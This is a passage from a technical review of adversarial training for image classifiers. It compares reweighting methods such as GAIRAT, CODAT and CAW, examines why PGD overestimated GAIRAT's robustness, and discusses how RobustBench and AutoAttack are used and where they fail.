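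The first sum is largest if all the weight goes to the image with the highest loss. The second is the KL divergence from equal weights, and $r$ sets the price of moving away from them. The maximum has an exact solution:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i / r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / r}}$$

Substituting these weights into the objective leaves only the network's parameters to optimise, by minimising $r \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/r}\right)$. The method is "doubly robust" because the attack finds the worst perturbation for each image and the weights emphasise the images with the highest losses.

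The logarithm is applied to an average over the whole training set, so a gradient from one batch would be biased. Sow and colleagues correct for this with a running average of the exponential terms. They also want the gradient to account for how the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. This calculation fails if the perturbation is exactly on the limit, so they add a logarithmic barrier that keeps it just inside.

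They prove that, under standard assumptions, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the objective is zero. This does not guarantee that the resulting network is robust.

The weighting formula is closer to a rule of thumb than its derivation suggests, because $r$ is a free choice. With cross-entropy loss, the weight is proportional to $p_y(\tilde{x})^{-1/r}$. Training starts with $r = 10$, which gives an image with a true-class probability of 0.1 a weight 1.25 times that of an image with 0.9. At epoch 40 of 60, $r$ drops to 1 and the ratio between the two weights becomes 9. At epoch 50, $r$ drops to 0.1 and the ratio exceeds three billion, far above anything in GAIRAT.

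The experiments used a ResNet-18 and three ways of finding the perturbation: plain gradient steps, PGD's sign steps, and Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes. In the table, "weakest classes" means accuracy under PGD-20 on the least robust 30% of classes. The last column uses Adam.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, AT | AutoAttack, sign steps | AutoAttack, Adam | Weakest classes, AT | Weakest classes, weighted |
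|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.22 | 44.41 | 44.20 | 28.35 | 40.36 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 39.55 | 38.69 | 39.46 | 6.25 | 17.10 |
| SVHN | 46.27 | 48.32 | 49.13 | 47.21 | 53.79 |
| SVHN, imbalanced | 41.13 | 41.44 | 42.38 | 33.67 | 41.10 |
| STL10 | 32.58 | 33.71 | 34.59 | 10.07 | 17.62 |
| GTSRB | 57.83 | 57.25 | 57.70 | 27.03 | 28.35 |

The version with plain gradient steps has results only on CIFAR-10. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 45.58% on the balanced set and 40.06% on the imbalanced one, 0.4 and 0.5 points better than standard adversarial training. The other two versions were slightly worse than standard adversarial training on both sets. Under PGD-20, all three led by 8 to 9 points on balanced CIFAR-10, so most of that lead was specific to PGD. The other two versions did better on SVHN and STL10, gaining 1.1 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack on the balanced sets. The weighted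 minimax risk of Zeng and colleagues reached 40.9% on balanced CIFAR-10 in the same tests, 4.3 points below standard adversarial training.

Sow and colleagues chose their settings using a tenth of the training data rather than the test images, which is better practice than most of these papers follow. But their tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so the half-point differences on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance.

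The large gains on the weakest classes are the method's most striking result, but they were measured only with PGD. GAIRAT also reached 37.45% on this measure, nine points above standard adversarial training, even though it is weak under AutoAttack. The PGD results are therefore not enough to conclude that the weakest classes became more robust.

### Weights for whole classes

Other researchers have weighted classes instead of single images and tested class robustness with AutoAttack. *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 points in robust accuracy between classes and lists training methods that try to reduce them. One is CODAT (class optimal distribution adversarial training), which Zhi, Yu and colleagues presented in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025). In their example, a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 kept 71.9% accuracy on ships but only 21.2% on cats.

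CODAT also looks for the worst distribution, but over classes, and it limits the distance from equal weights with the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. If $R_k$ is the average loss on the attacked images of class $k$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses over the $K$ classes, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta} \; \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma}\right)$$

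Training with these weights is equivalent to minimising $\bar{R} + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma$, the average loss plus a penalty on the differences between class losses. Zhi and colleagues typically set $\eta$ below one, so a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets less than twice the weight it would have if all classes were weighted equally. The formula can give a negative weight to a very easy class. With $\eta = 0.25$, this happens if its loss is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

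The table shows the CIFAR-10 results on a ResNet-18. CFOL and WAT are earlier methods that shift weight towards the worst class during training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, average | PGD-100, worst class | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.81 | 47.01 | 22.00 | 18.80 |
| TRADES | 82.38 | 49.52 | 28.50 | 24.50 |
| CFOL | 81.37 | 43.01 | 32.30 | 22.10 |
| WAT | 80.05 | 46.80 | 36.30 | 30.90 |
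| CODAT | 80.62 | 46.57 | 37.30 | 32.30 |

CODAT raised accuracy on the worst class by 13.5 points under AutoAttack, nearly as much as under PGD-100. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points under AutoAttack and by 3.2 points on clean images. Compared with TRADES, which uses no class weights, CODAT's accuracy was 7.8 points higher on the worst class and 3.0 points lower on average. CODAT does redistribute robustness between classes, but it doesn't make the network more robust overall.

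Testing with PGD alone can overstate gains in worst-class accuracy. CFOL's lead over standard adversarial training in worst-class accuracy shrank from 10.3 points under PGD-100 to 3.3 under AutoAttack. If the worst-class gains from doubly robust reweighting shrank similarly, they would mostly disappear.

The CIFAR-100 results are weak evidence about the worst class, because each class has only 100 test images. CODAT raised the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), which adjusts the training labels instead of the loss weights, addresses this problem by reporting accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes. It also tests with AutoAttack.

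### Weighting in vision-language models

In 2025 the idea behind ARoW reached CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP can handle classes it was never specifically trained to recognise, which is known as zero-shot classification. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images from Tiny ImageNet. They then tested it on Tiny ImageNet and 14 other datasets. Their method, CAW (confidence-aware weighting), adds two terms to the cross-entropy on attacked images:

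$$\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}, y) + 2\left(1 - p_y(\tilde{x})\right) \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_0(x)\right) + \left\| f(\tilde{x}) - f_0(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2$$

Here $p_0$ and $f_0$ are the predictions and image features of the original, frozen CLIP, and $p$ and $f$ are those of the model being trained. The weighting factor is the same as in ARoW. The penalty instead compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with the frozen model's prediction on the clean image, and the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence is reversed. The last term keeps the model's features close to those of the original CLIP, so that fine-tuning does not erase what CLIP had learned.

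Under AutoAttack, CAW's robust accuracy averaged 33.51% over the 15 datasets, compared with 31.63% for TGA-ZSR and 31.55% for PMG-AFT, the two strongest earlier methods. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100 by 1.4 points for CAW and 1.7 for PMG-AFT, much smaller drops than GAIRAT's. However, the perturbation limit was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

We can't tell from the lead over the other methods how much the weights contribute, because the methods' losses differ in several ways. Naghavian and Tavassolipour tested their loss with whole terms removed, but only under PGD-100. Average accuracy was 30.39% with cross-entropy alone, 33.64% with the weighted KL term and 34.92% with the full loss. They didn't try the KL term without its weight. They note that they didn't test adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

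## Why PGD missed the weakness

GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training, but it appears more robust under PGD on cross-entropy. Most of the proposed explanations account for only one of these facts. A misleading gradient could make PGD miss a weakness but wouldn't create one. Neglecting the guarded images, or training too hard on difficult ones, could create a weakness, but PGD should then be able to find it.

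### The direction of a cross-entropy step

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of directions, one towards each rival class, meaning any class other than the true one. The rival's probability sets the weight of each direction, because the derivative of $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$. If the attacker multiplies the logits by $\alpha$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z) = \alpha (1 - p_y) \left( \sum_{j \ne y} q_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right), \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{\alpha z_j}}{\sum_{k \ne y} e^{\alpha z_k}}$$

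where $p_y$ is now the true class's probability after scaling, and $q_j$ is rival $j$'s share of the total rival probability. The factor in front of the bracket is positive and the same for every pixel. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it discards this factor, and the step depends entirely on the shares.

Take an image with ten classes, a true logit of 1.0, a nearest rival at 0.8 and the eight other rivals at 0.3:

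| Factor $\alpha$ | True-class probability | Nearest rival's share | Gradient strength, $\alpha(1-p_y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 1.93 |
| 10 | 88% | 95% | 1.25 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.0000002 |

Without scaling, 83% of the rival weight goes to classes that are much harder to reach than the nearest one. This matters when changing a pixel raises some rivals' logits and lowers others'. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the nearest rival's logit by 1, lowers each of the other rivals' by 0.5 and leaves the true logit unchanged. The unscaled gradient for that pixel is proportional to 0.17 × 1 − 0.83 × 0.5 = −0.24, so PGD darkens the pixel, and the nearest rival's logit drops further below the true one. With a scaling factor of 10, the sum is 0.92, so PGD brightens the pixel.

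Hitaj and colleagues instead argued that their logit-scaling attack succeeds because a large factor strengthens the gradient and so restores its flow from the loss to the image. But in the example, a factor of 10 makes the gradient only 1.5 times stronger, and PGD would take the same step even if the gradient were a thousand times stronger. They also thought that the same factor weakens the gradient in a network with standard adversarial training, but they did not explain why the two networks would react in opposite ways.

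The shares suggest that unscaled PGD already targets the nearest rival when a network separates it clearly from the others, so a larger scaling factor only brings the gradient closer to the point where rounding corrupts it, as at a factor of 100 in the table.

This derivation shows what flat probabilities would do to PGD, but it doesn't show that GAIRAT's probabilities are flat. The closest measurement comes from Kanai and colleagues, who repeated the logit-scaling attack and traced the weakness of GAIRAT and similar methods to small logit margins. They found that weighting reduced the margins of the less important images without increasing those of the important ones. Small margins fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the shares depend on the gaps between the rival classes' logits, not on the true class's lead. A direct test would measure these gaps and count the pixels where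 the gradients of the cross-entropy and CW losses have opposite signs.

Results with other losses are also consistent with this explanation. The CW loss puts all the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class without scaling the logits. On a WRN-32-10, GAIRAT's accuracy under this loss was within two percentage points of its accuracy under logit scaling. The DLR loss, which also targets the highest-scoring wrong class, lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by a similar amount in tests by Yang and colleagues.

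### Rounding errors

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, start from the same sum over rivals but argue that PGD overestimates robustness because rounding errors are large relative to the useful part of the gradient. To correct this, they rescale the logits before every step, with a separate factor for each image that makes $\alpha(1-p_y)$ as large as possible.

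They compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy in 100-step attacks on 15 CIFAR-10 networks. On 14 of them, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with this loss than with cross-entropy. On the remaining one, the network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradients were almost all zero, accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.12% with this loss and 40.07% with the CW loss.

Rounding is a convincing explanation for Atzmon's network, but it is unlikely to explain GAIRAT's results. The logits of Atzmon's network are so far apart that the attacker has to shrink them, whereas the attack on GAIRAT worked by enlarging them. In the ten-class example, the unscaled gradient strength is 0.83, far above the level at which rounding matters. Yu, Xu and colleagues did not test GAIRAT, but running ordinary PGD on it in double precision would settle the question. Accuracy should fall sharply if rounding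 is the cause and hardly change if the direction is.

Their results on the other 14 networks don't separate the two explanations, because rescaling changes the shares as well as the precision. But they show that aiming only at the nearest rival isn't always best. On a WRN-34-20 by Rice and colleagues, the CW loss left 55.22% accuracy, while the rescaled cross-entropy left 53.66%. In the ten-class example, the factor that maximises the gradient strength is about 4.2, which gives the nearest rival only half the weight. Giving the other rivals some weight can evidently help an attack, perhaps because the class that is nearest at the start is not always the easiest to reach.

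### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the CW loss also has a weakness. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the true class's logit. If the terms point in opposite directions at a pixel and one is much larger, the larger term alone determines which way the attack changes that pixel. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the attack can move an image at 0 by up to 2 units in either direction. The term that lowers the true class's logit moves it to +2, where the model still classifies it correctly, so the attack misses an adversarial example near −2.

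To measure the imbalance, they take the pixels where the two terms conflict and split them by which term is larger. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the summed absolute gradients of the margin loss over the two groups, the gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left( \frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1} \right)$$

The margin decomposition attack avoids the problem by first attacking one of the two terms on its own, switching terms at each restart, and then attacking the full margin. On six of 17 defences, it lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best other untargeted attack.

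GAIRAT was not among the 17, but *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* gives comparable figures. The table lists its GAIRAT results below those of Ma and colleagues. All the results are for wide networks on CIFAR-10. The adversarial interpolation network is by Zhang and Xu. Feature scattering, sensible training and bilateral training are three other defences with strongly imbalanced gradients.

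| Network | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 36.65 |
| Sensible training | 60.61 | 60.68 | 34.19 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 36.61 |
| MART | 55.84 | 56.09 | 50.94 |
| GAIRAT | 57.09 | 44.96 | 42.29 |

CW was no more effective than PGD on the four imbalanced networks, because the imbalance is in the margin loss itself. But on GAIRAT, CW found most of the weakness. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* also tested GAIRAT with an ensemble that includes margin decomposition, and accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than under AutoAttack. Imbalance between the two margin terms therefore can't be the main reason PGD failed on GAIRAT. The mixture of rivals, which CW removes, is still a better explanation.

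Ma and colleagues found that label smoothing was one cause of the imbalance. In standard adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. They suspect a similar effect in MMA (max-margin adversarial training), which stops perturbing an image once the network misclassifies it and so, like GAIRAT, concentrates on the boundary. They think this pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all the wrong classes. Cross-entropy then fails to single out the nearest rival class, but they did not measure whether this happens in GAIRAT.

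Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained a ResNet-18 on single-step attacks with a large random start, and as they increased the label smoothing, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to about 75%. They also developed an attack that uses a second network without masked gradients to rescale the logits and steer the perturbation. On a wider network trained the same way, accuracy was 72.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 64.6% under CW, but 29.7% under 50 steps of their attack.

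Switching to ten-step attacks in training removed most of the masking. GAIRAT also trains on ten-step attacks, but it gives almost no weight to the images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so the attacks have little influence on how the network treats those images.

### Evidence for and against gradient masking

The CW results showed that if GAIRAT masks gradients, it mainly masks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If the derivation is right, this gradient points towards a mixture of rival classes and is neither zero nor noisy.

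Results from black-box attacks partly support this view. On GAIRAT, both Square and SPSA were more effective than PGD-100. A milder version of this pattern appears when the parts of VIR's weight are tested separately. With standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18, accuracy was 3.7 points higher under Square than under PGD-100. Weighting by VIR's confidence score alone reduced the difference to 0.2 points, and the full weight reduced it to 0.5, because both made PGD less effective without doing the same to Square. With weighting by the divergence alone, which did not raise accuracy under PGD, the difference was 5.1 points.

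Black-box attacks can also miss a weakness, because their results also depend on the loss they use. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary SPSA succeeded on 25% to 38% of images against three of the imbalanced networks, slightly fewer than PGD. Using the margin decomposition losses in SPSA raised its success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points. Square's success on GAIRAT may therefore come partly from its use of the margin.

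Adding PGD steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, which Hitaj and colleagues took as another sign of masking. This is weak evidence, because the same was true of standard adversarial training. On the imbalanced networks, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each also lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation only slightly, from 72.48% to 70.70%, while margin decomposition lowered it to 45.07%.

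*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) offers apparent evidence against masking. It compares each image's one-step perturbation with its ten-step PGD perturbation, and measures how much successive PGD perturbations change direction. A similarity of one means that two perturbations point in the same direction.

| Network | One-step and PGD similarity | Similarity of successive PGD perturbations | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
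|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published GAIRAT network | 0.676 | 0.563 | 66.5 | 58.5 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 0.676 | 0.558 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.447 | 0.295 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

By these measures, the published GAIRAT network looks no worse than the unweighted one. But that network is almost certainly GAIR-RST, so the measurements are weak evidence about GAIRAT itself. SPSA was also weaker than PGD on this network, leaving 70% accuracy, but stronger than PGD on GAIRAT.

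The measures also cannot detect an error that both perturbations share. Both come from the cross-entropy loss, so they can agree closely while pointing toward the wrong class. The accuracy figures suggest that this may have happened here, since the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 8.0 points for the GAIRAT network and only 2.0 for Carmon's. These gaps are rough, because the figures are all multiples of half a per cent, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. The similarities do suggest that the gradient was smooth, which would fit a consistent error in direction better than noise.

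### The attack that sets the weights

The mismatch between training and test attacks, which the GAIRAT and LRAT papers blamed, plausibly hurts GAIRAT more than standard adversarial training because GAIRAT uses PGD for two purposes. Both methods use PGD to create training images, so the mismatch alone can't explain GAIRAT's deficit. But GAIRAT also uses PGD to decide how much each image counts. If PGD fails to fool the network on an image that CW could break, GAIRAT counts the image as guarded and nearly stops training on it.

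### Neglected images

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* attributes the weakness of GAIRAT and MAIL to their neglect of less vulnerable images, which could help explain why PGD missed it. Suppose an image survives the PGD attack with a true-class probability of only 0.4. In standard adversarial training, the cross-entropy loss still pushes the true-class logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.6. In GAIRAT, if the image has the maximum geometry value of 10, its raw weight is 0.00005 and the gradient almost vanishes. Training can therefore stop improving the image as soon as PGD fails, even if the true class is only slightly ahead.

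Neglect alone cannot explain the PGD results. If the guarded images simply lost their robustness, PGD would break some of them, their geometry values would fall, and GAIRAT would give them large weights again. This feedback should protect them only against PGD on cross-entropy, so an image can lose its robustness to CW without regaining weight. Neglect may also explain why the probabilities would become flat, since training does not push the true class's probability far above those of the other classes once PGD has failed.

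The weight floors in LRAT and VIR fit this combined account better than they fit neglect alone. In both methods, adding the floor raised accuracy under AutoAttack but lowered it under PGD. If the floor had only restored robustness to neglected images, accuracy should have risen under both attacks. The floor seems to have restored some real robustness and removed some apparent robustness that appeared only under PGD. However, the changes were all smaller than one point, and neither experiment used GAIRAT's weights.

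One result is hard to reconcile with this account. When Wang and colleagues trained MAIL-AT on CW examples and used those examples to set the weights, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by seven points. If the main problem were that cross-entropy PGD misses vulnerable images, using CW to find them should have helped. But the experiment changed the training images as well as the weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A better test would keep GAIRAT's usual training images and change only the attack used to count the steps.

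### Hard examples and overfitting

The premise that images near the boundary deserve more weight may be wrong. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ranked training images by quality and found that training on the better half caused almost no robust overfitting. Overfitting worsened as they kept more low-quality images. They conjecture that a network forgets robust features when it has to learn attacked versions of low-quality images. The VIR paper cites this study to support its warning against relying too heavily on vulnerable images.

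Liu and colleagues, who found the same problem with hard images, also analyzed it theoretically. For logistic regression on data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, they proved that training on harder examples leads to a higher robust test error, and that the difference grows with the perturbation limit. For nonlinear networks that fit their attacked training images well, they derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change with its input. The bound is higher for harder training images, which suggests greater vulnerability but doesn't prove it, because a network's output can change quickly in places without affecting its predictions.

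When they added images to the training set from easiest to hardest, the network could benefit from the hard ones too, but only if they stopped training early. GAIRAT does nearly the opposite of stopping early, since its weights take effect at about the time overfitting normally begins.

The evidence is mixed. Yu, Han and colleagues traced overfitting mainly to images with small losses, and ARoW, by Yang and colleagues, successfully emphasises vulnerable images.

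Extra weight on hard images helps in ARoW and hurts in GAIRAT, possibly because the two methods weight different loss terms. GAIRAT multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which pushes the network to fit the given label. ARoW multiplies a penalty on the difference between the attacked and clean predictions, so a network that is uncertain about the clean image can stay uncertain about the attacked one. Liu and colleagues observed that methods which reduce overfitting avoid fitting hard attacked images to their fixed labels, by adapting either the images or the targets. The clean prediction in ARoW's penalty can serve as such an adaptive target, which would explain the different effects of the extra weight.

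If emphasizing hard images is harmful, it should lower accuracy under every attack, including PGD. Under PGD, GAIRAT has lower accuracy than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Overfitting to hard images might therefore explain why GAIRAT is weaker on those last two datasets, but it doesn't explain why PGD missed the weakness.

### Comparing the explanations

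The table shows what each explanation implies if it is the only one that applies. Transferred attacks are adversarial images made using one network and tested on another.

| Explanation | Black-box attacks | Transferred attacks | More PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected cross-entropy gradient | Can beat PGD, especially if they reduce the margin | Can beat PGD if the other network's gradient is sound | Little change |
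| Mismatch between attacks | Can beat PGD if they use another loss | Depends on the loss used to make them | Little change |
| Neglected images | Lower accuracy than standard AT | Lower accuracy than standard AT | Accuracy falls below standard AT |
| Fitting hard images | Lower accuracy than standard AT | Lower accuracy than standard AT | Accuracy falls below standard AT |
| Observed for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 | Beat PGD, and lower accuracy than standard AT | Not tested in these studies | Little change, and still ahead of standard AT |

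No single explanation in the table fits all the observations. Neglect and hard images can't be complete explanations, because PGD never exposed the deficit on CIFAR-10, even with more steps. A misdirected gradient explains why PGD missed it, but not GAIRAT's lower accuracy under attacks that avoid the cross-entropy loss. The mismatch explanation is consistent with the black-box results, but can't explain why standard adversarial training does better with the same training attack.

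The main gap in the testing is transferred attacks, though easy ones might reveal little. Ma and colleagues made adversarial images on networks with ordinary training and tried them on the four imbalanced defences. Only 9% to 11% succeeded, compared with 28% to 40% for PGD run directly on the defences, so the test did not reveal how vulnerable these networks were. Images made on an adversarially trained network would probably be a harder test for GAIRAT, because they would already have fooled a network with some robustness.

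The explanations are compatible if they act at different stages. After the burn-in period, the weights concentrate training on images that PGD can still get misclassified, including some that the network can only memorise. The other images receive almost no further training, so the correct class's lead over its nearest rival can shrink as long as PGD still fails to find an adversarial example. PGD is more likely to fail when the rival classes have similar probabilities, because it then pushes the image towards many classes at once. The final test uses PGD on the same loss, so it misses the same weakness.

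There is little direct evidence for this sequence. Researchers could test it by saving a GAIRAT network at every epoch after burn-in and tracking the images with a geometry value of 10. If the account is right, then on these images the nearest rival's share should fall and accuracy under CW should decline over the same epochs, while accuracy under PGD stays high. If CW accuracy instead declines mainly on images that already had low geometry values, fitting hard images would be the better explanation.

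## How defences are tested since

Most of the tools that exposed GAIRAT's weakness existed before the paper appeared at ICLR in May 2021. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in March 2020. The RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack, followed in October 2020, the same month as the GAIRAT preprint. Both reflect earlier advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) links AutoAttack's popularity to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommended using a diverse set of attacks, checking that they had converged, and designing adaptive attacks for each defence.

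Some later researchers cite Hitaj and colleagues when they scale the logits as a routine check for gradient masking, and papers on weighting use GAIRAT as an example of what a PGD test can miss. The papers on LRAT, MAIL and VIR all report results under CW and AutoAttack as well as PGD. Published accounts don't credit GAIRAT with the spread of AutoAttack.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under the same fixed attacks, so that authors no longer choose the test for their own defence. This only works if the attacks are reliable on every network in the ranking. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, therefore set three conditions for entry:

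- The gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- The network involves no randomness when it classifies an image.
- Classifying an image does not require an optimisation loop.

They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, although they allow exceptions for defences with a mathematical guarantee. A weighted method meets all three rules automatically, because the weights affect only training and the finished network is an ordinary classifier.

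The RobustBench website also invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, partly to stop researchers from tuning defences to AutoAttack. It ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. In a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, one small network has 58.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but is listed at 58.50% because its authors also tested it with another attack.

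### The current leaders

As of May 2026, the CIFAR-10 table had 76 rows, including one for an undefended network. Bartoldson and colleagues' study of how robustness grows with scale produced the networks in first and third place. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, was second. The next two were a network from Peng and colleagues' study of architectures and one trained with images generated by a diffusion model. The table in this report compares these five entries with three lower ones.

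| Place | Network | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2 | MeanSparse | WRN-94-16, modified | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| 3 | Bartoldson | WRN-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 4 | Peng | WRN-70-16, modified | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 5 | Diffusion images | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 34 | GAIR-RST | WRN-28-10 | 89.36 | 59.64 |
| 35 | Carmon | WRN-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
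| 53 | MART | WRN-28-10 | 87.50 | 56.29 |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June 2026, still ranks Bartoldson's largest network first.

The leaderboard's 34th entry gives the architecture and both accuracies of GAIR-RST but identifies it only by the title of the GAIRAT paper, so a reader could easily mistake the 59.64% for the robustness of GAIRAT itself. The copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website does note the entry's slightly smaller perturbation limit.

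No title in the top ten mentions weighting training examples. The table doesn't describe the losses, so an entry ranked above GAIR-RST could still use weights. The entry in 18th place, with 63.89%, is the most likely candidate because its title refers to decision boundary dynamics.

Other changes have brought larger gains. A WRN-28-10 trained with diffusion images reached 67.31%, 7.7 points above GAIR-RST on the same architecture. The leading defences do not use weights, but this does not show that weights would harm them. In the VIR experiment with 20 million generated images, adding weights still raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points. It is unclear whether that would hold for networks as large as those of the leading defences.

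### Logit scaling as a routine check

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* shows how the logit-scaling attack entered ordinary practice. The paper proposes a defence against larger perturbations than usual and, for the attack, cites both Hitaj and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Carlini and Wagner. A ResNet-18 trained with the defence gave these results on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255:

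| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15 |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37 |
| Logit scaling | 100 | 20 | 51.26 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88 |

PGD did not come close to AutoAttack even with a thousand steps or a thousand restarts, but scaling the logits brought the same kind of attack to within 0.4 points. On GAIRAT, however, Kanai and colleagues found that logit scaling left accuracy more than ten points above the AutoAttack figure. Logit scaling can therefore reveal a problem, but a defence that does well against it may still have one.

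The network passed the other checks for masking. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD fell steadily to zero as the perturbation limit grew, and black-box attacks did less damage than the strongest gradient-based ones. Adding a further targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a larger network only from 58.04% to 58.03%. A five-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack therefore doesn't prove masking. Ordinary adversarial training also does worse under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a comparison with a network trained without the new method is more informative.

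GAIRAT has been used less often to test new attacks and masking measures than one might expect. Of the later attacks, only logit scaling was developed on GAIRAT. Ma and colleagues, Naseer and colleagues, and Yu, Xu and colleagues all tested their attacks on other defences. Gomes did test the published GAIR-RST network. A single-step attack and 25 steps of PGD both left it with 66.5% accuracy. On Carmon's unweighted network, the single-step attack also left 66.5%, but PGD left 59.0%.

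An iterative attack that does no better than a single-step attack comes close to the first warning sign that Athalye and colleagues listed. Gomes did not classify the network as masking its gradients, because PGD without a perturbation limit reduced its accuracy to zero and the black-box attack was weaker than PGD. The sample was only about 200 images, so the iterative attack's result is only a reason for further tests.

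### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack is now the usual test, and some researchers treat it as a safeguard against gradient masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masking is unlikely to inflate its results because AutoAttack includes the Square attack, which needs no gradients. This argument is reasonable for ordinary networks but does not always hold.

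Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) give the clearest counterexample in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only this front end on attacked images, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one epoch. The front end hardly changed the image, and every part of it had a usable derivative. Yet 50-step PGD with five restarts lowered the accuracy of an otherwise undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only from 91% to 88%. The Square attack lowered the same network's accuracy to 1%.

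Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for every query. This defeated Square as well. Square keeps a change to the image only if the output improves, and the random switching between networks probably hides whether the change helped.

An attacker can get around the front end because it barely alters the image. One adaptive attack runs the whole network forwards but computes the gradient as if the front end were not there. Another creates adversarial images for the classifier alone and submits them to the full network. The table gives accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The first row uses vision transformers, which lack the convolutional design of a ResNet. "AT" marks classifiers that were adversarially trained at the stated limit before the front end was added.

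| Classifier behind the front end | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transformers, chosen at random | 96 | 74 | 1 |
| Three networks, AT at 2/255, chosen at random | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| One network, AT at 2/255 | 95.2 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| One network, AT at 8/255 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 43.6 |

The best RobustBench entry at the time scored 71.1%, so the random ensembles would have appeared to match or beat it. RobustBench's entry rules exclude them because they are random. AutoAttack also detects randomness, but it only prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests a special version made up only of gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added the Square attack to that version themselves, so the recommended test would have been even weaker than the one they ran.

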